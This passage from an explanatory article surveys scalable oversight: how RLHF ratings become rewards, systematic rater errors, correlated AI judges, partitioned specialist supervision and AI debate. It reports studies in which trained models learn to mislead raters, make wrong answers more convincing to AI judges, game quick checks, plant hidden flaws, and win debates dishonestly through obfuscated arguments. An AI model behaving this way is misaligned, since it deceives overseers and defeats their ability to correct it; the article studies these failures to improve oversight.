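# Scalable oversight with AI assistance: can people with tools supervise models more capable than themselves?

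## The problem of supervising models that outperform their supervisors

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. It arises because developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, partly on people's judgments of the models' work. A rater compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. This depends on raters being able to tell which answer is better, which they often cannot do as models take on longer and more technical work.

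Suppose a rater has ten minutes to compare two programs of several hundred lines that a model wrote to solve the same scheduling problem. One is correct, but the other produces wrong schedules for a rare kind of input. Both run and pass the few small tests the rater has time to write, and the faulty one is more neatly laid out, so the rater marks it as better. Long reports raise the same difficulty, and checking them takes even more time. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to work out which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of its records. An expert could check the answer by reading everything, but that would take a lot of expert time for one training label.

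### How ratings become a reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the standard procedure for this method, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a model on example exchanges so that it answers requests instead of merely continuing the text. They then collect raters' comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score, called the reward. Finally, the original model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

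The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for ranking competitors from paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 70% of raters prefer the faulty scheduling program, the best-fitting scores put it ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, above the correct one. A thousand more raters of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the ranking. Averaging removes mistakes that scatter in both directions, but the reward model learns systematic errors, which many raters make in the same direction.

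Nothing in the formula refers to correctness. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the alternative. The method also assumes that people who could not write a good answer can still recognise one. That is usually true for a polite email or a short poem, but for the scheduling programs it is true only of people who have an afternoon to check them.

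Training copies the raters' mistakes into the model, and it also favors errors that raters miss. Answers with errors that raters notice get low scores and become rarer, while answers with errors they miss score as well as correct ones, so training does nothing to remove them. Over many rounds, the remaining errors are increasingly ones that raters do not see. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to research carried out by AI agents. They expect the worst trouble on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment shows.

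There is experimental evidence for the effect, though on small models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separated three things that are often lumped together as "ratings": whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and the automatic score that training raises. They trained a coding model with seven billion parameters on algorithmic programming problems. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. After training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, against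 540), so carelessness does not explain the rise. Faulty programs had become harder to detect. Before training they typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards some passed every one. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read and left the students more reliant on tests.

The programming reward in this experiment was a stand-in for human ratings. Wen and colleagues had too few ratings to fit a reward model, and a pilot study had shown that their raters mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This stand-in agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), which makes it a reasonable approximation of hurried checking. Their question-answering experiment avoided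 the need for a stand-in by using reward models based on real human judgments, and it showed the same pattern. With one of the two reward models, raters accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled raters far less often, which suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

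### Reward accuracy and the human limit

Two quantities make the problem measurable. Reward accuracy is how often the feedback matches what a fully informed, careful judge would decide. The human limit is the reward accuracy people reach without assistance.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that an AI rater was more accurate than a pool of online participants at checking ordinary factual sentences. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, and asked 475 participants to research whether each sentence was accurate. Individual participants matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time. The majority vote, based on five or six ratings per sentence, matched them 80.6% of the time, and an AI rater with a search engine matched them 87.7% of the time.

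Voting helped less than it would have if the raters had made their mistakes independently. In that case, five raters who each erred a quarter of the time would reach about 90% by majority vote. The shortfall suggests that mistakes cluster on the same sentences, where extra votes help less. Practice helped more than voting: in a later round, the same pool of raters, now more experienced, reached 82.7% individually, which is above the earlier majority vote. The human limit therefore depends on who the raters are, how long they have and how much they have practised. An experiment that compares assisted raters with hurried beginners can make any assistance look good.

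A harder problem is that a "fully informed and careful judge" may not exist. The reference labels in the Gemini study also came from people, though they were better judges. Without a better judge, nobody can calculate reward accuracy, and this is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) works around this with a design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and experts grade the outcome only at the end. Researchers can measure how well this works, but the results apply to future, stronger models only by analogy.

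### Two definitions and a rival name

The term "scalable oversight" has had two meanings. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of training a system when careful human evaluation is scarce. Their example is an office-cleaning robot. Its owner cares about how satisfied a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example, so training has to use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can do well on that check by sweeping the mess under the rug. Researchers therefore need to make the most of limited human judgment, for instance by using it to learn which quick checks are reliable and when.

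Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis from the supervisor's limited time and money to the supervisor's limited ability. They define the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". More time and money would solve the office robot's problem, but a supervisor who lacks the skill to see an error may keep missing it however long they look.

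In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the two definitions and argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece of it exceeds expert understanding. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they found that in leading open-source AI projects, human reviewers commented less per line of code as output grew. They also state that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

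Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight" because of this ambiguity, though "scalable oversight" remains more common. Its safety team explained in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a 2024 summary of its work, that it wants supervision of any single situation to come as close as possible to that of a human who completely understood why the system produced its output. "Scalable" can also suggest covering very many situations, as in monitoring, which the team did not want to promise. The accuracy of a reward depends on the quality of each judgment, so a laboratory that had people rate every output would still have a problem if the ratings were wrong.

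### Three kinds of help

Products often combine different forms of help for raters, which makes the forms easy to confuse. A tool is a checker whose result depends on something other than the model's opinion, such as a web source that contains the disputed figure, a run of the program on a difficult input, or a formal proof that a proof checker accepts. A tool's coverage is the share of judgments it can settle. Where a tool can settle the whole matter, developers can train on its result directly, as a verifiable reward, without raters. Lambert counts this kind of training as the newest of three parts of post-training, which turns a raw language model into a usable one. The other two are training on example answers and training on preferences.

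An AI assistant is a model that informs a human rater, who still gives the verdict. It may find evidence, criticise the output being rated or argue for one side. Its help can be excellent, but a persuasive assistant can also lead the rater into a mistake they would not have made alone.

Replacing human raters with an AI is attractive because it is much cheaper. According to Lambert, one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a judgment from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings have little noise but more bias. The experiment on programming students suggests that the claim of little bias in human ratings holds better for easy judgments than for hard ones.

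These forms can overlap, as in the fact-checking system that Jain and colleagues built, which uses a search engine as a tool. The system served as an AI rater when the researchers used its verdicts as labels, and as an AI assistant when they showed its findings to people. Its accuracy as a rater is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness as an assistant, which also depends on what people do with the findings.

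One proposed answer to the problem of scalable oversight is to give raters search engines, code execution, proof checkers and AI critics, and to train models on the resulting feedback. A rater who cannot judge a long program as a whole may be able to confirm that it fails on a particular input, once an assistant has found the input and a test run has shown the failure. If enough judgments can be reduced to checks like this, the feedback could be more accurate than people could make it alone, and it could keep improving as models get better at finding the evidence.

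The main objection in principle is that many ratings are not judgments of fact. A tool can establish whether a report's figures are right, but not whether the report focuses on what matters. Jain and colleagues remark that people are, by definition, more accurate than any AI about human preferences.

### What would count as success

Whether assistance raises reward accuracy in the way the proposal requires comes down to three questions.

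1. Does a rater with help judge better than a rater without it?
2. Do the rater and the machine together judge better than the machine alone?
3. Does the gain last when developers train a stronger model against the feedback?

A method can pass the first test and fail the second. If an assistant raised individual raters' accuracy from 75% to 82% in the fact-checking example, the raters would have benefited, but a developer who wanted the most accurate labels would still do better to use the AI rater alone, at 87.7%. The developer needs complementarity, meaning that people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Over-reliance works against this, because raters who follow the assistant when it is wrong do worse than they would have done unaided. When raters are given tools, the fair comparison is with an AI rater that has the same tools, since a model can also use a search engine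 or run tests.

The question about training is the hardest to answer because most experiments measure raters on a fixed set of outputs, while training changes the outputs. It reinforces whatever scores well, including any error that the assisted rater still misses, so a rater's accuracy on current outputs may not predict accuracy on later ones well. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues could write and run their own tests throughout, but their error rate still rose by 14 points after the model was trained to pass checks like theirs.

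## The argument that tools can lift feedback above human accuracy

The argument for giving raters tools has several premises. Checking work is often easier than producing it, so people can judge answers they could not have written. They still make mistakes, but training can average out the random ones, and a tool can correct those that many raters share, at least on the judgments it covers. If all of this holds, feedback can be more accurate than unaided human judgment, and models can learn to do better than their raters. The argument also depends on the checker making different mistakes from the model whose work it checks, an assumption that often goes unstated.

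### Checking and producing

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) states the premise that "evaluation is easier than generation". Football spectators who could never play professionally can still see who is winning, and buyers can compare two phones without being able to build either. In computer science, the formal version is that P is not equal to NP. Most researchers believe this, and it would mean that for a large class of problems a computer can check a solution quickly but can't find one quickly. Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, concluded that people with AI assistance would have an advantage over a similarly capable model whose work they evaluate. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he called this idea a common theme of scalable oversight methods.

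Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees reached the same accept-or-reject decision 77% of the time. This is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also does not show that either committee was right, since a shared bias toward fashionable topics would raise agreement without improving judgment.

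The premise holds for some tasks and fails for others, as Jason Wei (2025) shows in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every factual claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Such delays are central to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a theoretical model of an economy in which AI agents do much of the work. In the model, the cost of verifying a task rises with the time its results take to arrive. One of its historical examples is thalidomide, which chemists could make before anyone could verify its long-term effects.

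Leike lists exceptions too. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours. A more serious exception is work built to deceive. A malicious model could plant a hidden flaw in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it. Leike also doubts that checking is easier when the reviewer cannot safely run the code. Rewriting the program from scratch may then take less effort than finding a hidden flaw in it. Much of what makes programs easy to check is therefore the ability to run them, so in such cases the premise that checking is easier already assumes a tool.

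Even if checking work is easier than producing it, checking may still be too hard for a human rater. The premise compares the two tasks for the same worker, but in oversight a person checks the work of a more capable model. Checking a proof may take a tenth of the skill needed to find it and still take more skill than the rater has.

People can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and thorough test cases for a programming problem. Once these exist, a computer can check many solutions in seconds. Wei also argues that AI is easier to train on tasks that are more verifiable. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. If he is right, models will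 improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to supervise, but his argument offers little information about the tasks where raters most need help.

### Random and systematic error

A majority vote among independent raters is more accurate than a single rater if each is usually right, and less accurate if each is usually wrong. Suppose seven raters judge the same comparison. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 87% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because the wrong answer is more polished, the majority is right about 29% of the time. With 101 such raters, it would be right only about 2% of the time.

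An average can hide this. If raters are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, their average is again 70%, but a majority vote of seven is right only about 80% of the time. Adding more raters would eventually lower accuracy toward 75%, because the majority would be right on nearly every item in the larger group and wrong on nearly every item in the smaller one.

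Training on labels has a similar effect, but it pools judgments across similar items instead of across raters. Suppose the labels for a set of two-answer questions are right 70% of the time and the errors are random. A model trained to predict the labels does best by giving the correct answer a probability of 70%. If it then always outputs the more probable answer, it is right every time. But suppose raters are right only 40% of the time on long programs because they favor a tidy layout. The best prediction of their labels then gives the wrong answer a probability of 60%, and the trained model is wrong every time. Real models fit their labels less neatly than this, but the example shows how a model can be more accurate than its raters in one area and less accurate in another.

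In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a strong model can outperform a weak supervisor, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained strong models on labels from weaker models, which stood in for human supervisors. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* one possible reason a strong model might outperform its supervisor, which is that training brings out knowledge the model already has. If the model can already tell right answers from wrong ones, "give the right answer" may be a simpler pattern to learn than a set of unrelated mistakes. But a supervisor's systematic errors also form a pattern, so a capable model can learn them too.

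Later work suggests the prospects are more limited. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between models' capability and the similarity of their mistakes, beyond what accuracy alone would produce. If that trend continues, training one model on another's labels may bring smaller gains, since a student model can correct its teacher only where it does not share the teacher's mistakes. Leike, then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" despite focusing its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess was that its labeled fuzzy tasks do not benefit from reasoning, which would leave its methods little to improve.

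Whether errors are random or systematic also matters when an automatic checker provides the feedback. According to a survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning can tolerate some random noise in the checker. Accepting wrong answers generally does more damage than rejecting right ones. Consistently rejecting certain correct answers tends to slow learning, but if the checker accepts wrong answers that follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern and its progress may stall or collapse.

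### How much a tool adds

A tool can correct errors that no number of votes would remove, but only where it applies. Suppose people judge 1,000 comparisons and get 750 right. A tool can settle 600 of them with 95% accuracy, which gives 570 correct labels. People judge the remaining 400, which are somewhat harder, with 70% accuracy and get 280 right. The total is 850, a gain of ten percentage points. In general, if c is the tool's coverage, t its accuracy and h the accuracy of people on the judgments it does not cover, then

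reward accuracy = c × t + (1 − c) × h.

Even a perfect tool would raise the total only to 880, because people would still get 120 of the other 400 wrong. The table gives the total under other assumptions.

| Case | Correct from the tool | Correct from people | Total of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| Tool settles 600 at 95%, people judge 400 at 70% | 570 | 280 | 850 |
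| Tool settles 600 perfectly, people judge 400 at 70% | 600 | 280 | 880 |
| Tool settles 800 at 95%, people judge 200 at 60% | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Tool settles 600 at 95%, people judge 400 at 80% | 570 | 320 | 890 |
| Tool settles 600 at 95%, people judge 400 at 40% | 570 | 160 | 730 |

Extending the tool to 200 more comparisons helps as much as making it perfect. The table assumes that people get only 60% of the remaining 200 comparisons right, because tools tend to cover the easier cases first. If the remaining comparisons were no harder than the rest, extending the tool would help more.

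The row in which people reach 80% is the optimistic case. If a tool settles 600 comparisons, raters can spend two and a half times as long on each of the others. The tool may also settle part of a judgment when it can't settle all of it. For example, if it checks a report's figures, the rater can concentrate on whether the conclusion follows from them. The simple formula leaves out this second benefit because it treats each comparison as either covered or not.

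In the last row, feedback with a tool is less accurate than people were at the start. Training favors errors that raters miss, so this could happen if the comparisons the tool doesn't cover become harder to judge while its coverage stays the same. Leike describes the situation where people can no longer understand a model's outputs as "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

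### Checkers that share blind spots

AI checkers can cover far more than a search engine or a test run, because a language model will give a verdict on almost anything. A second model, or several, could fill the gap in coverage, but whether that helps depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap.

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of the errors they see. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss it 20% of the time and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses,

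P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each checker misses 20% of errors, the probability that both miss a given error is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.36 gives about 10%, more than twice the 4% rate for independent checkers.

That correlation is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, using 15 models with publicly available weights and five datasets. They examined the models' written verdicts and those of probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. For one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 when both models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. Choosing models from different families is a common safeguard, but with this probe it only reduced how often both models accepted the same false claim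 from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Individual accuracy also matters, so a more independent checker may be no improvement if it makes more mistakes.

Adding more models runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey statistics:

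effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against about 94% if the judges had erred independently. The best single judge reached 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. People often disagree about such sentence pairs, so some of these shared "errors" may be a consistent reading of the question that differs from the human majority's.

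A panel can still outperform its members when their errors are correlated, although the correlation limits the gain. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labeling products in online shops, used 21 judge configurations and estimated that they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every one of its members. The more practical danger is that a developer will treat 21 matching verdicts as 21 independent pieces of evidence and trust the result far too much.

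Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialized decision models at grading work against written criteria and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. The study could not determine whether this came from shared training,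 an overly literal reading of the criteria or disagreement among the human raters.

Some errors that models share can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example the claim that 61 is less than 72 with the claim that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In their illustration, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim, which proves at least 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, which looks the same as a correct answer. The test therefore gives only a minimum count of shared errors, and it is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves.

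Catalini and colleagues warn about organizations relying on AI to check AI work. In their economic model, the cost of human verification depends on scarce expertise, while the cost of AI verification falls as computing power grows. Firms switch to the cheaper option, and the share of work that appears verified stays steady. But if the checker and the worker fail in the same ways, the output drifts further from what people intended, and firms are left with "false confidence". Catalini and colleagues assume that correlated errors have a large effect and do not measure it. The correlations measured so far are substantial but well short of complete, so a second model still catches some of what the first one misses.

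Those correlations also come mostly from models judging fixed questions, and training could make the overlap worse. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes an experiment in which a model trained against an AI judge without access to correct answers learned to make wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, so adding a judge from another company would have given limited protection.

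Yang and colleagues see a tradeoff between how far a reward can scale and how independent its evidence is. Human judgments are independent of the model, but collecting them for every output is slow. An AI judge trained on human ratings can score far more outputs, though it may misapply what it learned from them. Rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers takes even fewer resources and requires no outside evidence. This can improve the model at first, but prolonged training can reinforce whichever wrong answer was already most common. Program runs and formal proof checks partly avoid the tradeoff because they scale easily and their results do not depend on the model's judgment. However, they need a specification, and a model that writes both a program and its tests can repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

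### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Another way to get independent evidence is to ask people an easier question. Yin and colleagues consider problems that span several fields, so no single expert can identify the right answer. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the illness is not heart disease. Their method, partitioned human supervision, uses such judgments to estimate how often a model is right, even when nobody knows the right answers.

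The method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, a randomly chosen specialist says only whether the answer is the option in their field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option. Because the specialist is chosen at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

Let A be the model's true accuracy and q the share of questions on which its answer differs from the option the specialist ruled out. When the model is right, its answer always survives. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of these at random, so its answer survives with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

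q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose each question has four options and specialists rule out the model's answer on 100 of 1,000 questions. Then q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A model with that accuracy gives 300 wrong answers, and each has a one-in-three chance of being the option ruled out, so specialists would rule out about 100 of them. The estimate is unbiased: it is right on average over repeated samples, though any single estimate may be too high or too low.

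Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs more labels. Matching the precision of n full answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is just under four times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the standard deviation across three runs was 1.7 percentage points for estimates from 300 full answers and 12.5 points for estimates from 300 rejections. Estimates that combined the two kinds of label were close to the accuracy measured on the full set of answers and varied much less.

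Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' answers from the benchmarks' known solutions, so these experiments test only the statistical method. Real specialists would sometimes rule out the correct option. If they did so at random in 10% of the cases where their option was correct, the estimate in the four-option example would fall from 70% to about 64%. The formula magnifies such mistakes because it multiplies q by K − 1, and collecting more labels would not correct them.

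The method measures average accuracy well but gives little guidance on any single answer, because an answer may be wrong even if it is not the option that was rejected. It is therefore better suited to comparing whole systems than to rewarding individual outputs. Yin and colleagues used it to guide an automated search through AI agent designs, and the resulting agents outperformed standard hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. They suggest that the approach could extend to some open-ended work, such as tracing a software fault by asking each component's engineers whether the fault lies there. It does not work for problems that cannot be divided into a fixed list of options, or that have no clear boundary between right and wrong answers.

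## What proofs about debate between AIs show

Debate also replaces the question people need answered with an easier one. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge who could not find the answer alone decides which model argued better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way and proved what it could achieve in an idealized setting. Later theorems have relaxed some of the paper's assumptions and added others.

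### The game

Both models see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner. Training rewards only winning, so one model's gain is the other's loss. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without holding a debate. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show where this is true.

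Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one. One debater, Alice, claims the sum is 51,206. The other, Bob, correctly says it is 51,200. Alice must then give the sum of each half of the list. Her two figures have to add up to 51,206, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob again picks a wrong part, and so on.

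| Halvings so far | Numbers still in dispute | Alice's claim | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 51,206 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 512 | 25,706 | 25,700 |
| 2 | 256 | 12,846 | 12,840 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,616 | 1,610 |
| 9 | 2 | 107 | 101 |
| 10 | 1 | 57 | 51 |

After ten halvings, Alice is claiming that one number in the list is 57. The judge looks it up, finds 51 and rules for Bob. The judge has checked ten small additions and one number, whereas adding up the whole list would have taken 1,023 additions. If Alice had given the true sum, she could have given true figures at every step, and Bob would have ended up disputing a number she had stated correctly. Her best strategy is therefore to tell the truth from the start. Doubling the list adds one round, so a million numbers would take about 20 rounds.

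Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes below an enormous number, with a judge who tests a single number at the end. They also describe a debate in ordinary language about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. A judge who stopped after the passport objection would have chosen wrongly, so the debate ends only when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge never sees most of the arguments for and against each place, but the one line of argument they do see is informative because both debaters were trying to find the strongest reply at each turn.

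### The theorem and its assumptions

To prove something about debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer procedure, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. With one adviser, who proposes a solution x for the judge to check, it can answer those in NP. The adviser succeeds if

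there is an x such that H(question, x) accepts.

With an opponent who can reply with any statement y, the condition becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) accepts.

A single adviser can show that a solution exists by producing it, but has no such direct way to show that a chess move is good against every reply. An opponent can test that claim by looking for a reply that beats the move. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the claim being tested. The theorem is that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, and both sides play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, as well as all of NP, and researchers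 generally believe it is much larger than NP.

Optimal play is a demanding assumption because it requires that neither debater ever miss a winning argument, even one that no real computer could find. Both debaters must also try to win. If they cooperated, or if the honest one lost on purpose, the judge would have no protection. The judge must apply H without error, and the evidence at the end must be genuine. Irving and colleagues note, for example, that two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin flip that nobody reveals. The theorem shows that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only".

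Their one experiment met two of these conditions by design. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and revealed pixels from it to a classifier, which had to identify the digit from those pixels alone. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could not fake a pixel, and the judge was a program that applied the same procedure every time. When a person judges two models' arguments about a research paper, the models can misstate the evidence, and the person does not apply the same procedure every time.

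In the original version of debate, an honest debater might have to simulate exponentially many steps of a computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which the honest debater can win by simulating only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that simulates exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the original treatment of simulations did not.

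Length is still a problem. A strong model may reach a conclusion through a short argument that only another strong model can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the same argument, spelled out in steps a person can judge, may be too long for any model to write. The debaters would then have to split the question repeatedly and examine only one path through it, as Alice and Bob did with the list, and this works only if someone knows which path to take.

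### When nobody can find the error

Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, ran experiments in which people played the debaters. They argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Irving recalled in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the researchers found ways for a dishonest debater to win, changed the rules to block those tactics and tried again. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous term and decide later what it meant, so the researchers introduced a form of cross-examination to make the debater commit to one meaning.

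Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that they had found a dishonest strategy they could not prevent. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that something was probably wrong somewhere, and the dishonest one could answer that an opponent who knew of a flaw ought to be able to point to it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and said that a dishonest debater could often create such arguments.

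The list of numbers shows why the strategy works. Suppose the numbers are payments in a ledger with printed subtotals, and one payment is wrong. Bob knows from the bank balance that the total is off by 6, but neither debater has time to add up the payments. Alice reads out the subtotals for the two halves, and Bob has to guess which half contains the mistake. His chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. After one wrong guess, all the payments still in dispute are correct and Alice wins. The judge cannot solve this by taking Bob's word that there is an error, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a ledger with no mistakes.

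Bob could check a ledger if he were given an afternoon to do the sums, but in other cases no realistic amount of time would help. The standard example, also from Barnes, is a debate over whether a very large number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes. Alice says that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and finding them may be infeasible for both debaters. Bob therefore knows that Alice is wrong but cannot tell which of her claims is false.

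Irving argues that the problem affects every method of scalable oversight in which models explain or criticize answers, because a model may be much better at finding evidence for a claim than evidence against it. No one knows how often it would arise in practice. The physics experiments show that people can use the strategy against other people, but not how readily training would lead models to it. Experiments with current models may understate the danger, because a debater that can't sustain a long argument has little opportunity to hide an error. According to Irving, models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours.

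### Letting the honest side express doubt

In the original game, Bob loses unless he can say where the error is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduces a protocol without this requirement. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each one is right. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches something the judge can check.

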